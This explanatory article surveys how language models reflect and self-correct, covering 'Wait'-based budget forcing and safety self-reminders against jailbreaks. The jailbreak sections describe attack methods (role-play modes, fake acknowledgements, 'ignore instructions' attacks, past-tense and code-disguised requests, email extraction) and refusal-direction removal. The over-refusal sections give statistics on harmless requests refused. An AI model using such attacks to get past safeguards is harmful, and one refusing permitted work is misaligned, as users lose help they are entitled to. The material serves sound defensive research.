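# Prompted reflection and error-driven self-correction in language models

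## What does it mean for a language model to reflect, and what can set it off?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It makes mistakes, and researchers have looked for ways to have it find and fix them during use, often without further training. In unconditional reflection, the developer makes the model reconsider every time, through a standing instruction or by inserting a word such as "Wait" into its text. In triggered reflection, the model reconsiders only when a signal, such as a failed software test, suggests that something has gone wrong. Unconditional reflection is easy to apply, but it uses computation on answers that were already right and can turn them into wrong ones. Triggered reflection avoids this only to the extent that its signal is reliable, and it takes experiments to determine whether the signal itself improves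 the results.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special control symbols. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. In each calculation, every layer of the network computes one vector (a list of numbers) per token, and the last layer's final vector determines the probabilities for the next token (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023, *Think Before You Speak*). The model can't erase a token once it is in the text and can only write more after it.

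The probabilities also roughly measure the model's confidence. A common summary is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token holds nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. For two tokens, entropy is one bit when each has a probability of 50% and about 0.08 bits when the split is 99% to 1%.

Chat systems usually put a system prompt, written by the developer, before the user's first message. It can contain facts as well as instructions. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the Claude apps use one to supply the current date and encourage certain formatting habits. Reasoning models also write a long chain of thought before the answer, and a special end-of-thinking token separates the two. That token has a probability like any other, so outside software can insert it early or block it.

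Every new token depends on all the earlier ones, including the model's own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives an example in which the experimenter asks a model what 1 + 1 is and plants the sentence "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without correcting the sentence when it appeared in the model's own reply, but when it appeared in the user's message, the model replied that 3 was wrong and the answer was 2. The two cases differed only in the markers showing whose turn it was. All the techniques below that add text, such as a reminder, a "Wait" or a test report, work by changing what the next prediction depends on.

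### Reflecting without correcting

Reflection is text in which a model reconsiders what it has written or is about to do. Much of it involves no self-correction, in which the model replaces a wrong or harmful output with a better one.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reflection changes a model's answer. They collected solutions from eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and used another model to find each place where a candidate answer appeared. They treated everything after the first candidate as reflection and compared each candidate with the one before it, checking whether the answer had changed and whether it was right. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. The method doesn't count reflection that happens before the first candidate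 answer, such as when a model abandons a bad approach halfway.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "rethink," which concerns the overall strategy, from a "recheck," which concerns whether a single step is correct. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reflection on easier problems consisted mostly of rechecks.

Correction also takes two abilities that need not go together. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) use a distinction from educational psychology between error detection (recognising that something is wrong) and error correction (producing something better). A model may be able to produce the right answer and still give no sign that its current one needs revising. It may also fail to fix a mistake after being alerted to it. *FoE* (2026), short for "forest of errors", inserted prompts that signalled a mistake and found cases in which the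 model denied the error or left it in place.

### Where reflection enters and what starts it

Two questions sort most of the techniques. The first is where the reflection enters: in the prompt, during the reasoning, or after an answer. The second is what starts it, and here there are four possibilities:

- nothing, so that it happens on every input or at fixed points;
- a warning sign, meaning an indirect cue such as the model's confidence;
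- a fallible detector, which examines the output and reports an error but may be mistaken;
- a reliable error signal, such as an exact check that the output fails.

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) wrap every user request, whatever its content, in sentences telling the model to answer responsibly. This self-reminder is an invitation to reflect, and the model may or may not write anything in response. Budget forcing, from *s1* by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), also needs no specific trigger, but it acts during the reasoning. The software suppresses the end-of-thinking token and appends "Wait", whether or not the answer so far is right. Once the model has answered, the simplest technique is to ask it to review its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023)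 asked the model to assume its answer might be right or wrong and to report any serious problems.

Warning signs are harder to interpret. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) present SafeRemind, a defence that computes the entropy at the end of each line of reasoning and inserts a safety reminder when it falls below a threshold, meaning the model is unusually sure of its next token. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, instead interrupt a mathematical solution when average confidence over a stretch of recent tokens drops too low. SafeRemind targets compliance with harmful requests and *Reflective Confidence* targets mistakes in mathematics, so the two methods do not contradict each other. But since either high or low confidence can be used to trigger reflection, a confidence level alone does not show that the model has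 made an error.

In the programming version of *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its own unit tests (small programs that check another program's output) and reflects when its code fails them. These tests can be wrong, and on one benchmark 16.3% of the programs that passed them were incorrect. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) uses a more reliable signal. Each ARC puzzle comes with worked examples of inputs and outputs, so the software can run a candidate program on the inputs and check whether its outputs match exactly. A mismatch proves that the program is wrong, but a program can match every example and still fail on the test case.

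| Technique | Where reflection enters | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder, Xie and colleagues | Prompt | Nothing |
| Budget forcing, Muennighoff and colleagues | Reasoning | Nothing |
| Review prompt, Huang and colleagues | After the answer | Nothing |
| SafeRemind, Kim and colleagues | Reasoning | Warning sign: low entropy |
| Reflective Confidence, Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning | Warning sign: low confidence |
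| Reflexion for code, Shinn and colleagues | After a failed attempt | Fallible detector: tests the model wrote |
| Program repair on ARC puzzles | After a failed candidate program | Reliable error signal: exact check on worked examples |

Some combinations are missing for a good reason. For example, an error in the output can't trigger a reminder in the prompt, because the reminder comes before the model writes anything. At most, a filter could add the reminder to requests that look suspicious.

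### Two terms with double meanings

"Pause token" has two senses. Goyal and colleagues, who coined the term according to *Catch Your Breath* (2025), meant a trained symbol with no meaning. Normally a model that has read K tokens computes K vectors in each layer before it produces the next token. Goyal and colleagues append M copies of the pause symbol to the input and ignore the model's output until the last one, so the network computes K + M vectors in each layer instead. The symbols add no information, but they allow more computation, which the model has to learn to use. With a one-billion-parameter model, pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning (the later, task-specific stage) improved results on eight of nine tasks, by as much as 18 points on a question-answering test. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and some scores fell.

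The other sense covers ordinary words such as "Wait". The word has a meaning and appears often in the human writing the model was trained on, and it changes which continuation is likely. Its effect comes from the text that follows it, which a reader can inspect. *Oops, Wait* (2026) looks at whether a "wait" comes before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before that point, the word usually extends or reopens the reasoning, while after it, the word mostly introduces a double-check of a solution already reached. A trained filler symbol produces no text that reconsiders anything, so it doesn't produce reflection in the sense used here and has no row in the table.

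"Self-correction" is the more troublesome term. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field, found it applied to everything from a model reviewing its own answer unaided to systems with search engines and code interpreters. Some of the early successes relied on oracle feedback, an error signal taken from the known correct answer. RCI, a prompting method from 2023, used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Reflexion did something similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles: it compared each attempt with the correct answer and told the model whether it had succeeded. (A method's name therefore does not settle its place in the table, since Reflexion draws on different signals for different tasks.)

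Huang and colleagues ran such a procedure with and without the answer key. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% at the first attempt. When they used the key to decide when to stop, up to two rounds of self-correction raised the score to 89.7%. Without the key, the score fell to 41.8% after two rounds. Most of the gain with the key could have come from the key alone. The questions have five options, so a program that replaced each rejected answer with a random untried option would fix half of the errors in two tries and reach about 88% without any reflection. Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for cases where the model has only its own abilities to rely on.

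### What a fair comparison needs

To compare reflection after a detected error with reflection every time, both versions need the same model and tasks, and should start from the best first answer the model can give. This last condition is easy to break. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues wrote clearer instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

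The same goes for outside information. Kamoi and colleagues point out that if a system uses a search engine only while correcting, the experiment cannot show that correction improves on the best possible first answer, because the system could have used the search engine for the first answer too. They are more lenient towards code interpreters, because a model can't easily use one to improve a program it hasn't written yet.

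When a failed test triggers reflection, the error message may also give the model information about what went wrong. If triggered reflection gets better results, the cause could be the timing or this extra information. Testing a version in which the model is told only that it failed would help separate the two.

A fair comparison also requires equal computation. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, one round of review takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five. A single first answer is therefore too weak a baseline, since the same calls could have produced several independent answers for a majority vote. That comparison is relevant because, as Tao and colleagues argue, a model that revises without new information may in effect just be answering again. Reflection inside a single response also uses computation. In the solutions that Kang and colleagues examined, the text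 after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model. For triggered reflection, the total should include the computation used to run the detector.

Finally, experimenters have to count both the wrong answers that reflection corrects and the right answers it makes wrong. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the net effect. If a is the share of first answers that are right, ρ the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects, and δ the share of right first answers that it makes wrong, then reflection changes accuracy by ρ(1 − a) − δa. With oracle feedback, an answer key stops revision as soon as the answer is right, so δ is zero and the experiment can't show how often reflection would otherwise make right answers wrong.

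The net change in accuracy can mislead even without an oracle. If a model first answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a method that corrects 50 wrong answers and spoils 40 right ones raises accuracy by one percentage point. A method that corrects 10 and spoils none has the same net gain. Adding a perfect detector, so that only wrong answers are revised, would raise the first method's gain to five points but leave the second's at one.

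Safety experiments also need to count both repairs and spoiled answers. A repair here means that the model now refuses a harmful request, and a spoiled answer means that it now refuses a harmless one, which is known as over-refusal. The attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed, measures only the repairs, so Kim and colleagues also tested their defence on XSTest, a benchmark that includes both harmless and harmful requests.

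## Do safety reminders in the prompt work, and what do they cost?

Developers train chat models to refuse many harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round that training. Many early jailbreaks told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, then gave the harmful request to that character. One of the first defences was the self-reminder, a safety reminder added to the prompt. It needs no retraining or access to the model's internals, so anyone building a service on a model can add it. In tests since 2023, it has blocked most attacks in some cases and very few in others, depending on the model and the attack. It has also made some models refuse far more harmless requests.

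### The original experiment

Xie and colleagues took the idea of self-reminders from psychology, where the term means cues that people set for themselves to stick to an intended behaviour. They had also noticed that many jailbreaks worked by telling ChatGPT it was in a special "mode", and reasoned that an instruction outside the user's text could keep it in a responsible mode.

Their reminder puts one developer instruction before the jailbreak and another after it. The first tells the model that it "should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content" and asks it to answer the query responsibly. The second repeats the quoted instruction, beginning with "Remember".

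To test it, they collected jailbreak prompts from a public website and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time against ChatGPT with no defence. They paired each prompt with ten harmful instructions, some asking for misinformation and others for things like scam emails or malicious software, giving 580 cases. They ran all of them five times. They used two automatic methods to determine whether each attack had succeeded, and people checked the cases where the two methods gave different results.

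| Model | Attack success without reminder | With reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

The starting rates aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the team had selected jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT. The reductions are more informative, and Vicuna's is by far the smallest in relative terms. Its developers had fine-tuned Meta's Llama without much emphasis on safety. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder can get a model to apply the values it learned in training but can't supply values that training left out. That is plausible, but one model is weak evidence for it. Vicuna's attack success rate also fell by 17 percentage points, more than GPT-4's 15 or Llama-2's 9, so its reduction was smaller only relative to its starting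 rate.

The reminder worked better against requests for scams and malicious software than against requests for misinformation. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because scam and malware requests are more openly harmful and often contain giveaway words such as "blackmail". Some jailbreaks were also more likely to get past the reminder, particularly those that gave very detailed instructions or told the model in advance not to mention being a responsible AI. The team also wrote two attacks that targeted the reminder by telling ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's text. The defence mostly held, but two handwritten attacks are a weak test of whether it would stop a determined attacker.

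The reminder protected ChatGPT best when it had text both before and after the request. On its own, the text before the request worked better than the text after it. Tone mattered less. Versions that warned or praised the model also worked, with praise doing slightly better.

The researchers then had ChatGPT draft five reminders, and GPT-4 revised these and the handwritten one over up to ten rounds. In each round, GPT-4 received jailbreaks that had worked against the current version, listed reasons for the failure and rewrote the reminder. All the versions lowered the attack success rate on the original 580 cases, and the best revised version lowered it substantially further. One of ChatGPT's drafts had asked the model to reflect on its response and verify that it was safe. The best version doesn't ask for this and instead ends by telling the model to refuse anything harmful or misleading.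 The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this difference, but the difference fits what other researchers later found about how safety prompts work.

The reminder helped least in a privacy test, in which the attacker tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. With an ordinary jailbreak, the reminder cut the success rate for addresses at Enron's own domain from 62.6% to 21.0%. A multistep version added a fake acknowledgement, written as if ChatGPT had already accepted the jailbreak, and the reminder cut its success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the fake acknowledgement weakens the reminder. Many of the addresses were wrong, and with the multistep attack the share of correct ones fell from 56.0% to 46.4%.

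### The cost on ordinary tasks

The reminder adds 39 words to every request, which is little compared with the extra calls a model needs to review its answer. But it can change answers to requests unrelated to safety. Xie and colleagues ran ChatGPT on twelve standard language benchmarks with and without the reminder. Six scores rose and six fell, and eight of the twelve changed by less than a point. The largest gain was on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, from 79.88 to 82.64. The largest loss was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%.

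The researchers attribute both changes to more careful reasoning. When they removed the restrictions on answer format, ChatGPT gave more justification with the reminder than without it. For example, it rated the phrase "a better movie" as positive, explained what "better" implied, and added that it could not tell how positive the phrase was without more context. Such caution may help with yes-or-no questions, but on MNLI it can push the model towards "neutral" when a definite answer is right. The added justification is also the paper's best evidence that the reminder produces reflection, although the tasks contained nothing harmful.

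With the reminder, ChatGPT also added more statements about its responsibilities as an AI. Xie and colleagues concede that these statements are uninformative and could annoy users, another drawback that benchmark scores don't measure.

Other safety prompts can harm ordinary answers more. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested the official safety prompt for Llama 2, which goes before the request. Another model judged whether each answer to 100 ordinary instructions was better than one from an older OpenAI model. Llama-2-chat won 66% of the time without the safety prompt and 47% with it. Most other models changed much less. Vicuna fell from 68% to 65%, and one Mistral model rose from 56% to 59%.

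None of the twelve benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used contains harmless requests that look harmful, so the benchmarks can't measure over-refusal. But research on what safety prompts do inside a model gives good reason to expect it.

### What changes inside the model

A safety prompt could work by helping the model recognise that a request is harmful, or by making the model more likely to refuse. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs built around the same verb. For example, they paired a question about how to capture a person against their will with one about how to capture precious moments with a camera. The questions in the two sets also had nearly the same average length, so that the sets would differ in little except harmfulness.

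The researchers put these questions to eight open chat models, with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. For every question, they took the last layer's vector for the final input token, which the model uses to predict the start of its answer. They then plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt, so the models could already tell them apart. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably separate the groups further. It moved both in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses, which made the models readier to refuse both kinds of question.

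This can still be useful. Suppose a model gives every request a refusal score and refuses when the score is above zero. A harmful request scores −1 and an ordinary one −5, so the model answers both. A safety prompt that adds 2 to every score makes the model refuse the harmful request and still answer the ordinary one. But the model now also refuses a harmless question about killing a Python process, which might score −1.5 without the prompt because of the word "killing".

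The same reasoning suggests that a safety prompt does little for a model that is already cautious. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt. Adding its official safety prompt raised its refusal rate on harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

Zheng and colleagues also used their finding to build a better prompt, which gives a more direct test of the explanation. They fitted a linear function, f(x) = w·g(x) + b, where x is the vector for a question, g(x) is a version of it reduced to four dimensions, and f(x) rises with the probability of refusal. The vector w is then the "refusal direction". Next, they replaced the words of the safety prompt with adjustable vectors and trained these while leaving the model itself unchanged. If x₀ is a question's vector with the original prompt and x₁ its vector with the trained one,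 the training minimises

- −log σ(f(x₁) − f(x₀)) for a harmful question, and
- −log(1 − σ(f(x₁) − f(x₀))) for a harmless one,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first expression gets smaller as f rises and the second as f falls, so training pushes harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. A further term trains the prompt to keep harmful and harmless questions distinguishable, and another limits unrelated changes to the vectors.

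On a separate benchmark of harmful questions, the eight models complied with an average of 46.9% without a safety prompt, 9.8% with the Llama 2 prompt and 1.6% with the trained version. The trained version also reduced false refusals on new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. When the researchers removed the refusal term but kept the term for telling harmful and harmless questions apart, compliance was 7.8%, not much better than with the original prompt. When they kept the refusal term and removed the other, it was 1.8%. These models could already recognise harm, so their main problem was failing to refuse.

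Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, reached a similar conclusion for LLaVA-1.5, which handles images as well as text. They asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse each request, then measured how much a defence changed the average probability of refusal for harmful and harmless requests, and how far apart the two sets of probabilities were. Reminders in the system prompt raised both averages without necessarily widening the gap, which they call "safety shift". A prompt asking the model to be responsible, as in the 2023 method, raised the share of harmful requests that the larger version of LLaVA refused on one benchmark from 30% to 47%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 96% to 92%.

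In the same analysis, rewriting the user's request before the model answers it, for example by first analysing the user's intention, tended instead to widen the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests. When a rewrite was combined with a reminder, refusals of harmful requests rose while refusals of harmless ones stayed level or fell. A reminder therefore needn't increase over-refusal if something else in the system helps distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

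*Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety across languages, reviews research on how models represent refusal internally. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction from a model's internal vectors suppresses refusal and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole families of directions that can control refusal, rather than just one. Zhao and colleagues located separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines responses to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, likewise treats recognising harm and refusing as apparently separable processes. If a jailbreak leaves the recognition intact, a push towards refusal may be enough to make the model refuse.

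### Models with weak safety training

This research also helps interpret the Vicuna result. Of the eight models that Zheng and colleagues tested, only Llama-2-chat and CodeLlama-instruct had clearly gone through extensive safety training, yet safety prompts had large effects on several of the others. Orca-2 complied with 54% of the harmful questions without a prompt and 2% with the Llama 2 safety prompt, and a version of OpenChat fell from 58% to 3%. The prompt also cut the average success rate of a jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string to the request, from 54.1% to 13.3% across the eight models. There were exceptions, such as an early Mistral model that still complied in 66% of these attacks.

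A safety reminder can therefore work without extensive safety training. The model apparently needs to recognise harm and follow an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and it may acquire both abilities in other ways. Xie and colleagues are probably right that a reminder can't supply these abilities, but a developer can't tell whether a model has them just from whether it had safety training.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) reports much less encouraging results from a test in which 72 models controlled a simulated robot in a patient's hospital room. Each model received a description of the room and a list of the robot's skills, and had to reply with an action in a fixed format or refuse. The 270 harmful instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another's medication. Another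 model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

Nakao and Takemoto then applied the 2023 reminder, with "ChatGPT" changed to "AI", to the 17 models that had violated the principles in more than 80% of cases. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. Fifteen of the 17 models improved, but the largest drop was only 13 percentage points and no model ended below 71.9%. Their explanation for the limited effect, similar to the one Xie and colleagues gave for Vicuna, is that a reminder depends on safety-related representations the model already has, and weakly trained models have few of them.

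The same models might also respond better to a reminder in an ordinary conversation than in the robot setting, since earlier research that Nakao and Takemoto cite found that models refuse less reliably when they have to answer in a structured format. The test included only the least safe models. It left out the Claude models, which averaged a violation rate of 13.5% with no reminder, so the study doesn't show how a reminder would affect them.

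To measure over-refusal, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one that the robot could carry out. Across the 17 models, the reminder had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, which rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. But for medgemma-4b-it, a small medical model from Google, the rate rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made the model useless for the task. Yet this model can't have become much safer, since all 17 still had violation rates of at least 71.9% on the harmful instructions. A uniform push towards refusal would not produce that pattern, and the study does not explain it in detail.

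*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which compared eleven defences, also found that over-refusal with the self-reminder varied widely between models and datasets. Anyone using a reminder has to test it on their particular model, with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Newer models and attacks

Researchers still use the fixed reminder as a baseline for new defences, as *Self-Guard* (2026) does for reasoning models. Some newer methods, such as SafeRemind, insert a reminder during the reasoning instead. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, November 2026) tested the original wording, including the name "ChatGPT", on a different type of model, the diffusion language model. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, working on several at once, instead of writing from left to right.

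They tested three such models on one set of plainly harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. They measured over-refusal with 180 harmless questions from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. They also compared the reminder with their own defence, ReFuse, which trains two simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from the model's internal vectors, one using the vectors for the prompt and the other using those for the still-blank answer. If the classifiers' combined score is high enough, the software returns a standard refusal before the model writes anything.

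| Model | Attack success: no defence | Reminder | ReFuse | Harmless questions refused: no defence | Reminder | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 63.29% | 28.41% | 3.31% | 12.22% | 20.56% | 15.56% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 61.05% | 26.62% | 3.99% | 10.00% | 20.56% | 15.56% |
| Dream | 44.27% | 13.86% | 13.23% | 28.33% | 27.49% | 33.33% |

The reminder more than halved the average attack success rate on all three models, so the method carries over to a type of model that Xie and colleagues did not test. It also increased refusals of harmless questions by eight to eleven percentage points on the two LLaDA models. It did not increase them on Dream, but Dream already refused more than a quarter of these questions. Refusals of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions stayed below 3% on average for all three models.

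The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On LLaDA, the reminder reduced the success rate of requests rephrased in the past tense from 50.29% to 4.57%. When attackers hid the request inside another task, such as completing a story or a piece of code, the rate fell from 100% to 50.56%. The reminder had almost no effect on an attack designed to exploit how diffusion models fill in blanks, where the rate fell only from 97.14% to 94.86%.

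Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, use the name "Self-Reminder" for a different procedure, in which the model repeatedly analyses its previous responses, writes down what it has learned about attacks or safety rules, and adds these notes to later prompts. Their closest equivalent to the 2023 method is a separate condition that gives the model a fixed safety prompt. Against an attack that disguises requests as code, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful output 58.0% of the time with no defence, 56.8% with the fixed prompt and 40.1% with their Self-Reminder. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 5.1%, 4.9% and 8.0%, so the more elaborate procedure didn't always help. Comparing published results for "Self-Reminder" therefore requires checking which method the researchers used.

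ReFuse doesn't make the model reflect, but its results also bear on whether to intervene on every request or only on suspicious ones. It acts only on requests that its classifiers flag. On the two LLaDA models, it stopped far more attacks than the reminder and refused fewer harmless questions. Even the classifier that reads only the prompt reduced attack success on LLaDA to 11.27% without increasing refusals on XSTest. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models already represent harmful and harmless requests differently. A classifier can use this difference directly, whereas a reminder makes the model more cautious with all requests.

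On Dream, however, ReFuse barely beat the reminder against attacks and refused more harmless questions, so a trigger isn't always better. Unlike the reminder, ReFuse also needs access to the model's internal vectors and about 2,000 labelled requests for training and calibration. When Hazimeh and colleagues let an automated attacker see ReFuse's scores and use them to rephrase its requests over nine rounds, the attacker succeeded on 11.11% of its harmful goals.

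## What happens when "Wait" is inserted into a model's reasoning?

Developers can insert pause tokens before a model gives its answer. These can be trained filler symbols or ordinary words such as "Wait". Filler symbols help mainly when the model has trained with them from the start, but "Wait" needs no extra training in a reasoning model. Inserting "Wait" a few times often raises accuracy on mathematics a little, though the gains vary between models and tasks, and inserting it many times can lower accuracy.

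### Why filler tokens need training

Goyal and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 billion tokens of web text. In the pause version, they inserted copies of the pause symbol at random positions, filling 10% of each sequence. They trained the model to predict only the ordinary tokens, so it could learn to use the extra vectors without learning to write pauses. For each task, they then fine-tuned the model with 10 or 50 pauses after the question and reported the better result.

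Besides the 18-point gain in question answering, the one-billion-parameter model gained about 8 points on CommonSenseQA, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. It improved on eight of the nine tasks, while a model with 130 million parameters improved on six. The researchers suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity to use the extra computation, though it might be expected to need it more.

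Two checks suggest that the gains come from learning to use the delay. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to the input of a normally trained model did not improve its scores. A model that saw pauses in pretraining but not afterwards clearly improved on only two tasks, so most of the benefit came from the extra computation when answering. On GSM8K, ten pauses worked best, and the gain disappeared with 50.

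A developer can add pauses to an existing model during fine-tuning, but adding them only at that stage lowered the GSM8K score. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that normal pretraining strongly biases a model towards quick computation. To get the full benefit, a developer has to pretrain the model with pauses, which is expensive.

Meaningful words also allow more computation in sequence. Filler symbols give the network more vectors to process in parallel, but each calculation still passes through the same number of layers. When a model writes its reasoning out, each new token becomes input for the next, so with L layers and M written tokens, the answer can depend on roughly M × L sequential operations. For a model with 32 layers, 100 filler symbols still allow only 32 sequential steps, while 100 tokens of written reasoning allow about 3,200. A single "Wait" adds little computation itself,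 but the model may write hundreds of tokens after it.

### How budget forcing works

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing with a model called s1-32B. They made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Budget forcing itself involves no training. It is a rule in the software that runs the model, and it can set a maximum length for the reasoning, a minimum, or both:

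1. The model reasons as usual.
2. If the reasoning reaches the maximum length, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far.
3. If the model tries to stop too early, the software blocks the end-of-thinking token and appends "Wait" instead.
4. The model continues from "Wait". The software can repeat step 3 a set number of times before it lets the model answer.

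In the paper's example, a model has to count the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter but skips one of the two r's near the end, so it labels the eighth letter "y" and counts two. When the model tries to stop, the software blocks it and adds "Wait", as it would have done after a correct count. The model then writes that it should re-read the question, spells the word out correctly and counts three.

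### What the s1 experiments can show

In the best-known result, budget forcing raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the model went from 15 right answers to 17. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 92.6% to 93.0%.

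Some of these gains came from a token limit rather than from "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues also report scores with only a maximum of about 30,000 tokens, which makes a model stuck in a loop give its best guess. This limit alone raised MATH500 to 93.0% and GPQA to 57.6%, which is the whole gain on MATH500 and about a third of the gain on GPQA. It accounts for none of the gain on AIME.

The researchers then compared different words. They blocked the end-of-thinking token twice and added either nothing or one of three strings:

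| What the software did | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Continued twice, no string | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Continued twice, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Continued twice, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Continued twice, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

They conclude that "Wait" generally works best. But it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, 16 right answers to 15, and the two words tied on both larger tests, so the experiment can't show which is better.

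Even the main AIME result is weak evidence by itself. Suppose "Wait" changed only two results, both from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, both would help a quarter of the time. In the paper's comparison of two versions of the model trained on different data, AIME scores differed by 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.3 to +20.0. The interval for one model with and without "Wait" would probably be narrower, because many of its answers would stay the same. But 56.7% is the best score from several settings tried on the same 30 problems, and picking the best score tends to exaggerate the gain.

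The MATH500 result for continuing without a string is more informative. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, which means 14 fewer right answers. That drop would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level unless the continuation had changed more than about 40 results in total, with most of the changes cancelling out. GPQA accuracy also fell, by five questions. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that forcing this model to continue without giving it a word to continue from lowers its accuracy, and that a suitable word prevents this. It is much less clear whether adding the word is better than letting the model stop, and on MATH500 it was not.

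Muennighoff and colleagues tried two, four and six continuations and found that AIME accuracy improved at first but flattened out at six. They also warn that blocking the end-of-thinking token too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

### Do the gains replicate?

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the effects of budget forcing's maximum reasoning length and its insertion of "Wait" separately. In the original paper, accuracy rose steadily with reasoning length. Wu found that the maximum accounted for most of this rise. A low maximum forces the model to answer before it has finished reasoning, so accuracy starts low and recovers as the limit is raised. All four models in this part of the study showed this pattern, including two not fine-tuned on long reasoning. Such a rise is mostly evidence that interrupting a model lowers its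 accuracy, rather than that "Wait" improves it.

Wu also examined how answers to individual AIME problems changed as more "Wait"s were added. s1 solved one problem after the first "Wait", then got it wrong after the second but solved another. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. A user without an answer key would not know when to stop.

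For four other models, Wu averaged up to three runs per model:

| Model | No "Wait" | One "Wait" | Two "Wait"s | Answers unchanged by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82.0% |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

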